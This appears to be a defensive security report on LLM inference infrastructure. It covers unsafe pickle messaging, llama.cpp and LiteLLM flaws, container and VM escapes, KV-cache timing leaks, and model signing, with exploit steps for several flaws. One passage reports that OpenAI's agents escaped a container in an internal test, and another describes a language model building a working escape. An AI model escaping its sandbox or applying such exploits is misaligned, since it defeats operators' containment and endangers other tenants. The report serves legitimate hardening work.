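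| Flaw | Part that unpickled messages | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | The message broker for multimodal generation | Orca Security |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3060 | A receiver used when SGLang splits its work between separate workers | Orca Security |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | A backup system for models whose parts run in parallel | INCIBE |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-26210 | The scheduler, which listened on all network interfaces | OSV |

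When Orca published its findings, SGLang's maintainers had not responded to its reports or issued a patch. The flaws are in particular features that an insurer running a small model on one GPU may never switch on. The insurer would be more likely to need those features as the assistant grew.

### A memory error in llama.cpp

llama.cpp can spread a model over several machines with an optional *RPC server*. RPC stands for remote procedure call, meaning that one program asks another, usually on a different machine, to carry out an operation. The server doesn't use pickle, but in November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-137567, that can also let a stranger run code.

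The flaw is in how the server copies tensors. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describe the attack:

1. The attacker connects to the RPC server's port, which has no login, and asks where in memory the server keeps its buffers.
2. The attacker asks the server to copy data into a tensor with no elements. In that special case the server skips the check that the destination lies inside the buffer.
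3. The attacker supplies an address outside the buffer, and the copy overwrites other memory. The server crashes or, if the attacker chooses the address well, runs the attacker's code.

Faisal rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and ThreatRoundup rates it at 9.3. ThreatRoundup uses version 4 of the CVSS scale, and Faisal's score probably comes from an older version. The flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server on builds b11450 to b12657. The llama.cpp project released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure. Faisal reports that as of 27 November nobody had published an exploit and there were no reports of attacks.

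An earlier flaw in the same server had a similar cause. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* reports that the server skipped all its checks on a tensor if one field of the message was zero, so an outsider could read and write the server's memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes another flaw, which let outsiders make the server reuse memory it had already released. llama.cpp fixed these two flaws in builds b8492 and b8585.

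In August, another report pointed out that the fix for the first flaw rejected only the zero value and left other fields of the message unchecked. The project's GitHub page closed that report automatically because nobody had responded, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026). The reported flaw had a severity score of only 6.9, but the automatic closure means operators can't assume that the maintainers have reviewed every report about this component.

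### Whether an internal port stays internal

llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure", and warns people never to run it on an open network. vLLM's documentation likewise requires operators to keep its internal links on a secured network. Like Ray's maintainers, both projects rely on the network to keep strangers out, which is reasonable for ports that only a server's own processes should use. The high severity scores also assume that an attacker can reach the port, so they overstate the danger to a company whose workers share a network that nothing else uses.

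An operator can follow the documentation carefully and still be exposed, with no reason to suspect a problem. vLLM lets operators set a private address for the link that moves KV caches between workers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that PyTorch, which vLLM used to open the port, listened on all of the machine's addresses regardless of the one the operator supplied. It used the private address only when connecting to other machines. The program behind the port passed what it received to pickle. vLLM's maintainers reported the behaviour to PyTorch, which replied that it was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround that makes the port listen only on the chosen address.

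By default, Kubernetes lets any pod in a cluster connect to any other. Suppose the insurer runs a small web page for viewing logs in the same cluster as its inference workers, and an attacker gets into the page's pod through a malicious package. That pod has no GPU, weights or provider keys. But if a worker accepts pickled messages from any sender, the attacker can send one that runs code on the worker, with access to the weights, the prompts and the worker's credentials.

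An intruder who already controls one worker gains little by attacking another that serves the same model, since both hold the same weights and similar prompts. Unprotected traffic is therefore less dangerous in a cluster that runs only inference than in one shared with dozens of unrelated programs. The insurer probably has a shared cluster, and the Hugging Face intrusion and the LiteLLM malware show that attackers do get into individual pods. The maintainers' argument holds for a closed link between a few machines, but a warning in the documentation isn't enough protection in a shared cluster.

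### Safe formats, shared keys and mutual TLS

The easiest protection is to make a port unreachable. If all the workers run on one machine, they can listen only on localhost. Otherwise, Oligo Security recommends binding each socket to a specific network interface rather than all of them.

A *data-only format* such as JSON or msgpack can express numbers, text and lists but has no way to call a function. The receiving program reads the values, checks them and builds its own objects. JSON writes numbers as text, so a two-byte number can take eight characters or more. Programmers therefore usually send large tensors as raw bytes with a short description of their type and shape, as safetensors files do. The receiver must still check that description against the data. For example, llama.cpp's RPC server was vulnerable because it did not check a tensor's address.

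A data-only format doesn't identify the sender. For that, a program can use an *HMAC*, a short code computed from a message and a secret key:

1. The sender computes HMAC(k, m) from the shared key k and the message m, and sends both the code and the message.
2. The receiver computes the code again with its own copy of k.
3. If the two codes differ, the receiver discards the message before deserialising it.

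NVIDIA chose this method for TensorRT-LLM. It stops the attacker in the log viewer, who doesn't know the key. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a worker, because that worker holds the key and can sign a malicious pickle for the others. Modular's switch to msgpack removes the pickle problem in both cases, but if messages aren't signed, a stranger could still send the server valid commands. Using both methods protects against more attacks than either does alone. An HMAC doesn't encrypt the message, so anyone who can record the network traffic can read prompts in it.

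*Mutual TLS* adds encryption. In the ordinary TLS that protects websites, the browser checks the server's certificate. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two agree on a temporary key that encrypts the rest of the conversation. The insurer would run its own certificate authority and give each pod a certificate. The log viewer would have one too, so each worker would also need a list of which certificates to accept. ZMQ has a built-in alternative called CURVE, which encrypts connections and can restrict them to known keys.

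The cost depends mostly on how much data a link carries. Suppose one processor core can encrypt 2 GB per second:

- A 2 KB control message takes about one microsecond.
- The 3.3 GB cache from the claim file takes about 1.6 seconds, against 0.26 seconds for the transfer itself.

As an illustration, eight CPU cores in parallel could encrypt the cache in about 0.2 seconds, though the actual speed depends on the hardware. The receiver needs similar capacity to decrypt it. Some systems also copy the cache directly between GPUs on different machines without using the CPU, so ordinary TLS, which runs on the CPU, can't encrypt the transfer.

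The pickled messages in ShadowMQ and the later flaws were mostly small instructions sent between programs, so performance is a poor reason to leave them without a key or a safe format. Performance is a better reason to leave bulk transfers of the cache unencrypted, if the operator keeps them on a network that only the inference workers can use.

### What an ordinary account could do to the gateway

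Applications and employees throughout the company need to use the LLM gateway, so a list of permitted senders can't protect it in the same way. The gateway holds the company's provider keys, so it has to control what each user may do after logging in. On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed two flaws in how LiteLLM enforces this control. Infosecurity Magazine reports that both affect versions older than 1.83.9.

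The more severe one, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. LiteLLM has administrators, ordinary users and users who can only view information, but the function that changes the gateway's configuration didn't check which kind of user was calling it. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, someone with a read-only account could:

- read files on the server, including configuration files
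- replace the administrator's credentials and lock out the real administrators
- make the gateway download and run code from outside

The other flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let a user choose the address the gateway sent its requests to. This kind of flaw is called *server-side request forgery*. Normally the gateway adds the company's key to a request and sends it to a provider such as OpenAI. An attacker could name their own server as the destination and read the key when the request arrived.

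TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives scores of 8.7 for the missing check and 5.3 for the redirected requests. The second score seems low for a company like the insurer, because someone who steals a provider key can use it without any further login.

Check Point reported what an attacker could do, but attackers are confirmed to have used another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings, which can include a command that starts the server on the gateway's own machine. The test functions ran that command for anyone with a valid key, including the least privileged users. On 8 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack,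 CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

An attacker may not even need a valid key. Researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could bypass the login by combining this flaw with one in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses. Help Net Security found no details of the real attacks and no confirmation that the attackers used this method.

LiteLLM fixed the command flaw in version 1.83.7 by restricting the test functions to administrators. An insurer that upgraded to that version in June would still have had both flaws that Check Point described in October. Check Point advises companies to remove unneeded accounts and test permissions in practice. The insurer's engineers could test permissions by logging in with a read-only account and trying to change the configuration.

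When upgrading, they would also have had to avoid the malicious version 1.107.0, which attackers published eight days after Check Point's disclosure.

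## How far containers separate workloads on shared GPU hosts

An attacker who gets code running in one pod, through a malicious package or a flaw like those in LiteLLM, still has to get past the Linux kernel to reach other containers on the same machine. In the insurer's own cluster, those containers run its own programs, but on a rented GPU host they may belong to other customers, because cloud companies can save money by putting several customers on one machine.

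### How the kernel keeps containers apart

Edera, which sells stronger isolation, points out in *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* that the kernel treats a container as an ordinary process with some extra labels. Besides the usual namespaces and cgroups, three mechanisms can restrict that process:

- A *user namespace* translates user numbers, so a program can be root (the administrator) inside the container but an ordinary user outside it.
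- *Capabilities* split root's powers into parts, and a container normally gets only some of them. For example, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets a program change network settings.
- A *system-call filter* rejects chosen requests to the kernel. Docker applies one by default, but Kubernetes normally doesn't unless the operator asks for it.

The kernel carries out all these checks, so a program that can corrupt the kernel's memory can give itself new privileges and bypass the checks.

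In her conference slides *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security*, Moore (2026) counts reading or changing the host's files as a container escape, as well as running code on the host. One of her examples is a flaw in Buildah and Podman, two tools that build images, that let a container mount the host's files during a build. The machine that builds the insurer's images therefore needs the same protection as the GPU nodes.

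Attackers can escape a container by exploiting operator error, as well as flaws in the kernel or in the software that sets containers up. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* lists operator error, such as an overly privileged container, among the main ways to escape, and the intruder at Hugging Face used a privileged pod.

### What a container needs to use a GPU

Only part of NVIDIA's GPU driver runs in the host's kernel. The rest consists of libraries that must match the kernel part's version, so engineers can't simply put them in the image. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds them when the container starts:

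1. The *container runtime*, the program that creates containers, prepares a file system from the image.
2. The toolkit, running as root on the host, finds the driver's libraries and mounts them in that file system.
3. It also makes the GPU's *device files* available, through which programs send commands to the driver.
4. The runtime gives up its extra privileges and starts the container's own program.

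The second step is the weak point because a program with full control of the host works inside a file system designed by the image's author, who can replace a folder with a *symbolic link*, a file that points somewhere else. If the toolkit follows the link, it may expose the host's files to the container. Checking the path first helps, but another process may replace the folder with a link between the check and the mount.

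An attacker can exploit such a flaw just by getting the host to start a malicious image. A shared GPU cloud starts images for any paying customer, while an insurer that runs only its own images is exposed mainly if someone tampers with one.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that contestants at the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking competition escaped from containers through the toolkit. The details were under a 90-day embargo, so this result doesn't show whether the set-up step was at fault.

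Better-documented flaws in related software involve container set-up. Google Cloud describes one in containerd, which manages containers on Kubernetes nodes. When containerd restored a container from a saved copy, an attacker could insert settings for extra devices and host folders. These settings use the Container Device Interface, a standard for describing the hardware a container needs. Containerd processes them on the host before it starts any sandbox, so sandboxing the container offers little protection.

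The most common runtime, runc, had three flaws of this general kind in November 2025. Velasco explains in *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* that runc hides sensitive files by covering them with an empty device file. If an attacker replaced that device file with a symbolic link, runc could expose part of the host instead (CVE-2025-31133). An attacker could also exploit the container's console in a similar way (CVE-2025-52565) or redirect one of runc's own file operations to a sensitive kernel file (CVE-2025-52881). Velasco knew of no attacks at the time. AWS (2025) scheduled fixed versions of several container products for 5 November.

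Programs in a running container send commands to the host's GPU driver, and the system-call filter has to let them through. In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, has a severity score of 8.8 and can let an attacker run code or gain privileges. Two others, in the Linux component that manages memory shared between processor and GPU, let a program without special permissions cause a denial of service. On a shared node, one customer could presumably use them to stop other customers' work. TechRadar does not describe a container escape through any of the 14 flaws.

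### The claim that containers no longer contain

Depthfirst, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, said in 2026 that "Containers are no longer a security boundary." Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports Depthfirst's main evidence, including 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That number is weak evidence by itself, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security. The risk depends on how many of the flaws someone can use from inside a container.

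#### A flaw that works from a default container

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), disclosed on 29 April 2026, is the best support for Depthfirst's claim. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, in the *page cache*, to avoid fetching them from disk again. Copy Fail lets a program change the cached copy of a file that it should only be able to read.

According to Docker, an attacker needs nothing beyond what a default container provides. All containers on a host share the page cache, so changing a cached file can affect any other container that uses the same file from a shared image layer. If the insurer builds its log viewer and its inference server on the same base image, an attacker in the log viewer could alter a library that the inference server is using.

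An employee at Red Hat (2026) tried Copy Fail on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. He became root inside a container within seconds, but every attempt to reach the host failed because the container ran in a user namespace and had no real capabilities. He adds that a pod deployed by an administrator in the default part of the cluster might have been less well protected.

He tried the usual ways for a root user to escape a container. He doesn't report trying to change files shared with other containers, which is the danger Docker describes. The test is good evidence that strict settings can protect the host, but it doesn't show that neighbouring containers were safe.

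#### Flaws that need more

Several of the other flaws can be exploited only if the container has certain rights. The table draws on AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), Cybernews, and a blog post by Private DevOps.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs besides running code | What the attacker gains | Source |
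| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284) | The right to create certain network sockets or user namespaces | Root privileges | AWS |
| CVE-2026-53362 | The right to create network namespaces | Root on the host, from inside a container | Red Hat |
| CVE-2026-72018 | `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Root privileges | Cybernews |
| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | Apparently nothing more | Root privileges, and a container escape in researchers' tests | Private DevOps |

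An ordinary inference server doesn't need to change network settings, so the insurer can withhold `CAP_NET_ADMIN` without disrupting it. User namespaces are harder to judge, because one protected the host in the Red Hat test but iximiuz Labs warns that they may enlarge the attack surface. A program that creates its own user namespace becomes root inside it and can then reach kernel code that ordinary users can't. Attackers can exploit CVE-2026-53362 this way on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, which allows programs to create their own user namespaces by default.

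An operator can run a container in a user namespace and use a system-call filter to stop programs inside it from creating more user namespaces. Disabling user namespaces, as Red Hat suggests for systems that can't be patched immediately, breaks containers that run without root. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for scientists, warns that it also breaks Apptainer, a container system for research computers, and suggests disabling only network namespaces on systems that use Apptainer.

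#### What AI changed

AI systems helped find some of these flaws and are making them easier to exploit. XBOW, whose AI system did most of the work on CVE-2026-72018, says human reviewers had thought the bug too weak to matter. The flaw was in code that was written for IBM mainframes and that few people had studied until a redesign made it run on ordinary computers.

*Do containers still contain?* (2026), a blog post by a container security specialist, describes giving a language model the public write-up of a kernel flaw and asking whether the flaw could be used to escape a container. The model produced a working escape in two hours, using $13 of computing, by adapting a published exploit. Many kernel flaws have published exploits, and a specialist would previously have had to adapt them by hand. The post concludes that nobody should rely on a container to hold code that an attacker might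 control.

This conclusion is easier to defend than Depthfirst's general one. If the insurer runs only its own programs, a container still adds a step to an attack, and strict settings block several known steps. A GPU cloud that runs strangers' images has to assume that some customer will attack with the next unpatched flaw.

### How long fixes took to arrive

How long the insurer stays exposed depends on its Linux distribution. Red Hat made CVE-2026-53362 public on 1 July and had released all its fixes by 14 July. OpenShift was never affected because it runs on an older Red Hat kernel.

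Fixes for the Dirty Frag family were slower. Red Hat published its bulletin, *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), on 7 May and later added a variant, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300). In early June, Red Hat's *How to mitigate the "Dirty Frag" CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500, and "Fragnesia" CVE-2026-46300* listed ten OpenShift releases, of which seven had a fix for the main Dirty Frag flaw but only three had one for Fragnesia. Amazon Linux was not affected by Fragnesia because it lacks the necessary kernel module, according to AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026).

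AWS (2026) planned to release updated machine images for its Kubernetes service by 19 May and patches for Fargate, which runs containers without customers managing the machines, by 25 May. For its machine images with AI software already installed, it had at that stage named updated versions only for its own AI chips, not for NVIDIA GPUs. When Depthfirst made its claim, the latest Ubuntu release still had no fix for CVE-2026-80521, an escape flaw that the company had disclosed in August.

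Many victims are slow to install available fixes. Smith (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 27 August, 44 days after Red Hat's last fix. Smith also reports that OpenAI's agents used the flaw to escape a container in an internal test, separately from the Hugging Face attack.

A new kernel takes effect only after a reboot, and on a GPU node the NVIDIA driver must be compatible with it. The insurer therefore has to move or stop its assistant, restart the machine, check the driver and load the model again. This is another reason to keep spare GPU capacity, since without it an engineer may put off the update until a quiet weekend.

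### Stronger separation and its price on GPUs

Operators who run strangers' code have several alternatives to ordinary containers. These alternatives differ in how much of the host the workloads still share, and using a GPU changes how much they share.

#### gVisor

gVisor puts a separate program between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so the container rarely touches the real kernel. Google offers it as GKE Sandbox. In a bulletin about a flaw that gave attackers root on the host, Google Cloud reported that clusters using GKE Sandbox were not affected, and repeated its advice that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary".

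gVisor has to pass a program's GPU commands to the host's NVIDIA driver, so the program may still be able to exploit flaws in that driver. gVisor should slow the program only modestly once a model has loaded, because the GPU does the calculations and gVisor intervenes only when the program calls the kernel. Reading many small files during data preparation would slow down more.

#### MicroVMs

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, and Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a virtual machine, are common ways to use microVMs. E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, says one customer couldn't use Copy Fail to affect others because each microVM has its own page cache. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim follows from the design.

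The cloud company Vercel puts a container inside a Firecracker microVM and, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, treats the microVM, not the container, as the security boundary. Vercel's firewall runs outside the microVM and can add credentials to outgoing requests, so the customer's code never holds them.

A virtual machine normally needs *passthrough* to use a GPU. The host assigns it a whole physical GPU, and the NVIDIA driver runs inside the virtual machine, so a driver flaw endangers only that machine's own kernel. Firecracker was not designed for passthrough, so providers generally choose a larger virtual machine monitor (the program that runs the virtual machine). Kata Containers can also use these larger monitors.

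How much GPU capacity passthrough wastes depends on the size of the model. Four customers with models of 18 GB each could share one 80 GB GPU in containers, but with passthrough they would need four GPUs. The insurer's 70-billion-weight model fills two GPUs anyway, so passthrough would waste almost nothing. NVIDIA also sells vGPU, software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Part of it runs on the host, so the virtual machines again share some code, and two of the flaws fixed in May were in that part.

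#### Dedicated nodes

A customer can also rent the whole machine, so that only its own programs share the kernel and driver. This requires no software changes. If the insurer needs two GPUs and the smallest machine on offer has eight, it pays for four times as many GPUs as it uses unless it has other work for the remaining six. A program that escapes its container could still reach the insurer's other pods on that machine.

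#### Confidential computing

The options above protect the host and other customers from a workload, while *confidential computing* also protects the workload from the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host can't read. It also provides a signed statement of what software is running, which the customer can check before sending any data. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can be included in this protection. An attacker who took over the host could still shut the machine down but would see only encrypted memory.

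The cost for GPU work comes mainly from encrypting what passes between processor and GPU. Suppose encryption cuts the transfer rate from 50 GB per second to 4 GB per second:

- Loading 140 GB of weights takes 35 seconds instead of about 3.
- Bringing back a 3.3 GB KV cache from ordinary memory takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.07.
- A typical prompt is only a few kilobytes, so the delay is too small to notice.

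These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that the overhead is small for a server that keeps one model loaded and large for one that often moves caches in and out. Confidential computing does not stop a malicious model or package already inside the protected area.

### PwnEscape and the limits of virtual machines

In 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at pwn.ai, broke it using a flaw he called PwnEscape. The flaw's real identifier is CVE-2026-99999, although it looks like a placeholder.

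The mistake is in how the host's kernel handles network packets from a virtual machine. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains it as follows:

1. To save work, a virtual machine may send a packet without its *checksum*, a number for detecting transmission errors, and tell the host's kernel where to write it.
2. The host's kernel checks the packet's header, then writes the checksum at the given place. The attacker has chosen a place inside the header, so the write changes the header's recorded length from 20 bytes to 60.
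3. The kernel trusts its earlier check and copies 60 bytes from a packet that has only 28. The other 32 bytes come from neighbouring memory on the host and go out to the attacker.

iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo later turned this into full control of a host, by also changing memory that the host uses to run Firecracker.

#### What the researchers demonstrated

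The bounty notice quoted in Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) mentions reading and changing other customers' data and running code. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its real service, but that the researchers achieved the full takeover only on their own machines.

In that takeover, Firecracker ran as root and without its *jailer*, a companion program that restricts what an attacker can do after breaking out. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a notice about a flaw in the jailer, describes the jailer as a second line of defence. An attacker using the published exploit would therefore gain much less on a properly configured host. But the researchers also changed small parts of the host kernel's memory. Because the jailer relies on the kernel, it might not stop an attacker who can do that reliably.

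The Linux kernel's CVE team gave PwnEscape a severity score of 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assume an attacker needs some privileges inside the virtual machine. The difference hardly matters for a GPU cloud, since customers usually have full control of their own virtual machines.

AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. Companies that run their own virtual machines on KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, had to patch the host and reboot. Nobody had reported a malicious attack using PwnEscape.

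#### Whether virtual machines are still safer

The usual argument for virtual machines is that the software separating them is much smaller than the Linux kernel and so contains fewer flaws. PwnEscape weakens this argument because the flaw was in the host's ordinary network code, which still handles a virtual machine's packets, and not in Firecracker or KVM. Gerke's *PwnEscape hebelt die Isolation von VMs aus* traces the flaw back to 2008.

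Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), another such flaw that year, was in KVM itself and had gone unnoticed for 16 years. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, most hosts run the faulty code only if customers are allowed to run virtual machines inside their own. Another flaw, CVE-2026-5747, was in a Firecracker feature that is off by default, and AWS (2026) credits Anthropic with reporting it.

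Operators could avoid both Januscape and the Firecracker flaw by leaving optional features off, but PwnEscape affected ordinary networking. The kernel's developers accepted a fix on 8 October and added it to the main version on 14 October. At the end of the month, SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their own fixes. Gerke reports that the fix's author regards it as an additional safeguard, with fuller checks to follow. According to Clubic, some hosting companies didn't wait, with Netcup beginning to restart its servers to install the fix and Hetzner adding a temporary filter.

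An attacker may need less time than that. pwn.ai found the flaw in three days. A language model did much of the analysis for under $700, while people directed the search and checked the results. A researcher at Perplexity AI says he then rediscovered the flaw in under two hours with an AI assistant, after seeing only a screenshot of the bounty.

A microVM is still harder to escape than a container. Copy Fail, GhostLock and similar flaws give an attacker control of only the virtual machine's own kernel, and reaching the host takes a separate flaw. The evidence from 2026 supports running untrusted code in virtual machines and patching their hosts as urgently as container hosts.

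### Learning what another user typed without escaping

An inference server is designed to be shared, so no sandbox separates its users. One user may be able to learn about another's prompt by measuring how quickly the server answers.

#### Timing the shared cache

If a server shares its KV cache among all users, a fast first token reveals that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Suppose a colleague has asked the insurer's assistant about a confidential claim, using a standard form in which only the type of illness varies:

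1. The attacker copies the form and fills in one possible illness.
2. The attacker sends it to the assistant and measures the time to the first token.
3. If the illness is wrong, the server has to process the rest of the form from that point on. If it is right, the server finds more of the text in its cache and answers sooner.

With 500 possible illnesses, the attacker needs at most 500 requests. The gateway makes the attack easier by putting the same instructions before everyone's question, so all the prompts start the same way.

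Recovering free text is much harder. A server that processes 5,000 tokens per second saves only 0.2 milliseconds per cached token, which ordinary variations in network delay can easily hide. Many servers cache text in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. A matching block of that size saves 3.2 milliseconds, which is easier to detect, but the attacker has to guess all 16 tokens at once. Each guess puts the attacker's own text in the cache, so repeating a wrong guess will look like a match.

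The attack therefore mainly threatens predictable text, such as forms or a well-known document that someone may have uploaded. The attacker also needs access to the same cache while the victim's text is still there. Other users' traffic makes timing less reliable.

The cache can also affect the text of answers. Wimbauer and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence 100 times, because the number of repetitions in the answer depended on how the server managed its cache. They used this count to identify the server's software and did not try to recover anyone's prompt.

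#### What separate caches cost

The operator can stop the leak by giving each user a separate cache, for instance by mixing a secret value for each user into the hashes that identify cached text. Suppose 100 handlers each ask ten questions of 200 tokens, and the gateway puts 2,000 tokens of instructions before each one:

| Cache policy | Tokens the server must process |
| --- | --- |
| One cache for everyone | 202,000 |
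| One cache per handler | 400,000 |
| No reuse at all | 2,200,000 |

Separate caches double the work in this example, but memory may be the bigger problem. At 327,680 bytes per token, as in the earlier 70-billion-weight example, one copy of the instructions takes 0.66 GB, so 100 copies take about 66 GB of an 80 GB GPU's memory.

A better compromise is to share only the instructions, which contain no user's text, and keep everything after them separate. The server then processes 202,000 tokens, the same as with one shared cache. It repeats more work if many handlers ask about the same long policy document, because each needs a separate copy. The insurer could share those documents too, if it doesn't mind one handler finding out that another has used them.

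When the insurer sends prompts to an outside provider, it doesn't control the cache, so it should ask whether the provider shares cached text between customers or only within one customer's account.

#### Data left behind in GPU memory

If a program finishes and the GPU driver gives its memory to another user's program without clearing it, the new program can read whatever is left, including parts of prompts and answers. Clearing is quick even on a large GPU, since overwriting 80 GB at 2 TB per second takes 0.04 seconds. A provider should clear a physical GPU's memory and reset the GPU before passing it from one customer's virtual machine to the next.

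The driver can't protect users who share one inference server from each other, because the server keeps the same memory for as long as it runs. The server reuses blocks of the KV cache for different people and relies only on its own records of which block belongs to whom to keep their text separate. Zhao and colleagues' fuzzer found faults of this kind in vLLM and SGLang, where one request disturbed the stored state of another. For very sensitive work, such as medical claims, the insurer could run a separate copy of the server, which would require loading the model twice.

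## Checking where models and images come from before they run

Strong isolation limits what a bad image or model can do once it is running. The insurer can also avoid running one by first checking that the files are the ones its engineers approved and that they came from the expected people. Suppose it wants to check one image, which contains the inference server, and one model, which consists of 140 GB of weights, a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template.

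### What each check adds

The simplest check is a digest, the kind of hash that names each layer of an image. Changing one byte gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same one. The whole image also has a digest, the hash of a small list of its layers' digests, so a deployment file that names the image's digest fixes every byte of the image. But the insurer needs to get the digest from a trustworthy source. If an engineer copies it from a page that an attacker controls, it will match the attacker's image.

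A *signature* links a digest to a person or organisation. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. For a file f with digest H(f), signing and checking work like this:

1. The publisher computes σ = Sign(private key, H(f)) and publishes σ beside the file.
2. The insurer computes H(f) itself and runs Verify(public key, H(f), σ). This succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that digest.

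Signature checks let the insurer accept new versions without learning each digest in advance, but old signatures stay valid. An attacker who can write to the registry could put back last year's image, which has a flaw that researchers have since published. The image would pass the signature check, though a pinned digest would block it.

A *build attestation* is a signed statement about how someone made the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known framework for these statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the build system and gives its instructions, parameters, environment variables and the digests of the dependencies. SLSA grades builds by how hard the record is to fake:

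- At Build Level 1, the record exists.
- At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so a developer's laptop can't.
- At Build Level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

If a thief builds a package at home and uploads it, the attestation will be missing or will name the wrong build process.

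### One signature for a directory of huge files

A large model consists of dozens of files, and an attacker needs to change only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that covers all of them with a single signature. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The signing tool hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a *manifest*, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The tool then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

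To check the model, the insurer's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. At 1 GB per second per processor core, hashing 140 GB takes about 140 seconds on one core, or 18 seconds on eight if the disk is fast enough. Signing the manifest takes almost no time because it is only a few kilobytes long.

The manifest includes the chat template and configuration, so an edited template fails the check even if the weights are unchanged. However, the tool can skip files. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models exclude Git's housekeeping files, which is reasonable, but excluding more could let an unsigned Python script go unchecked.

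OMS works with any kind of key. Its developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service, because publishers then don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a training job:

1. The job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a login token.
2. The authority issues a certificate that links the job's key to that identity and expires soon after the job has signed the model.
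3. The job signs the model, and a log records the signature and certificate.
4. The job uploads the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

*Sentry* (2025) describes the resulting file as a set of layers. The innermost holds information about how the model was signed, the next adds the signature, and the outermost adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature.

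Anyone with a suitable account, including an attacker, can get a Sigstore certificate. A valid signature therefore means little until the insurer specifies whose signature it expects, and the verification command requires that identity.

### How a cluster refuses an image

Kubernetes can check signatures through admission control:

1. Someone asks the API server to create a pod.
2. The API server passes the request to a checking program that the operator has installed.
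3. The program looks up the image's digest and compares its signatures and attestations with a policy. The insurer's policy might require a signature from its own release process and a build record that names its own repository.
4. If the image fails, the API server rejects the request. If it passes, the program can replace the tag in the request with the digest, so that nobody can move the tag before the node pulls the image.

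The operator has to decide what happens when the checking program is down. Rejecting every request can prevent the cluster from recovering after a failure, while accepting every request gives an attacker a reason to crash the checker. Exempting Kubernetes' own namespace, kube-system, from checks avoids some of these problems, but the LiteLLM malware started its privileged pods in that namespace. An intruder who controls a node can also start containers on it without going through the API server.

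An admission check examines only the container image, not the model it loads, so one of NVIDIA's "model-free" containers would pass even if the operator had pointed it at a malicious model. The insurer can run a small program in the pod that verifies the model's signature before the inference server starts, or package the model as an image so that the same check covers it. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Maruseac recommends verifying a model every time it is used, which also catches changes made in storage after the download.

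### Bills of materials for AI

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An *AI-BOM* also covers models and datasets. For the insurer's assistant, it would list the base model, the adapter, the fine-tuning data and every package in the image. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI components.

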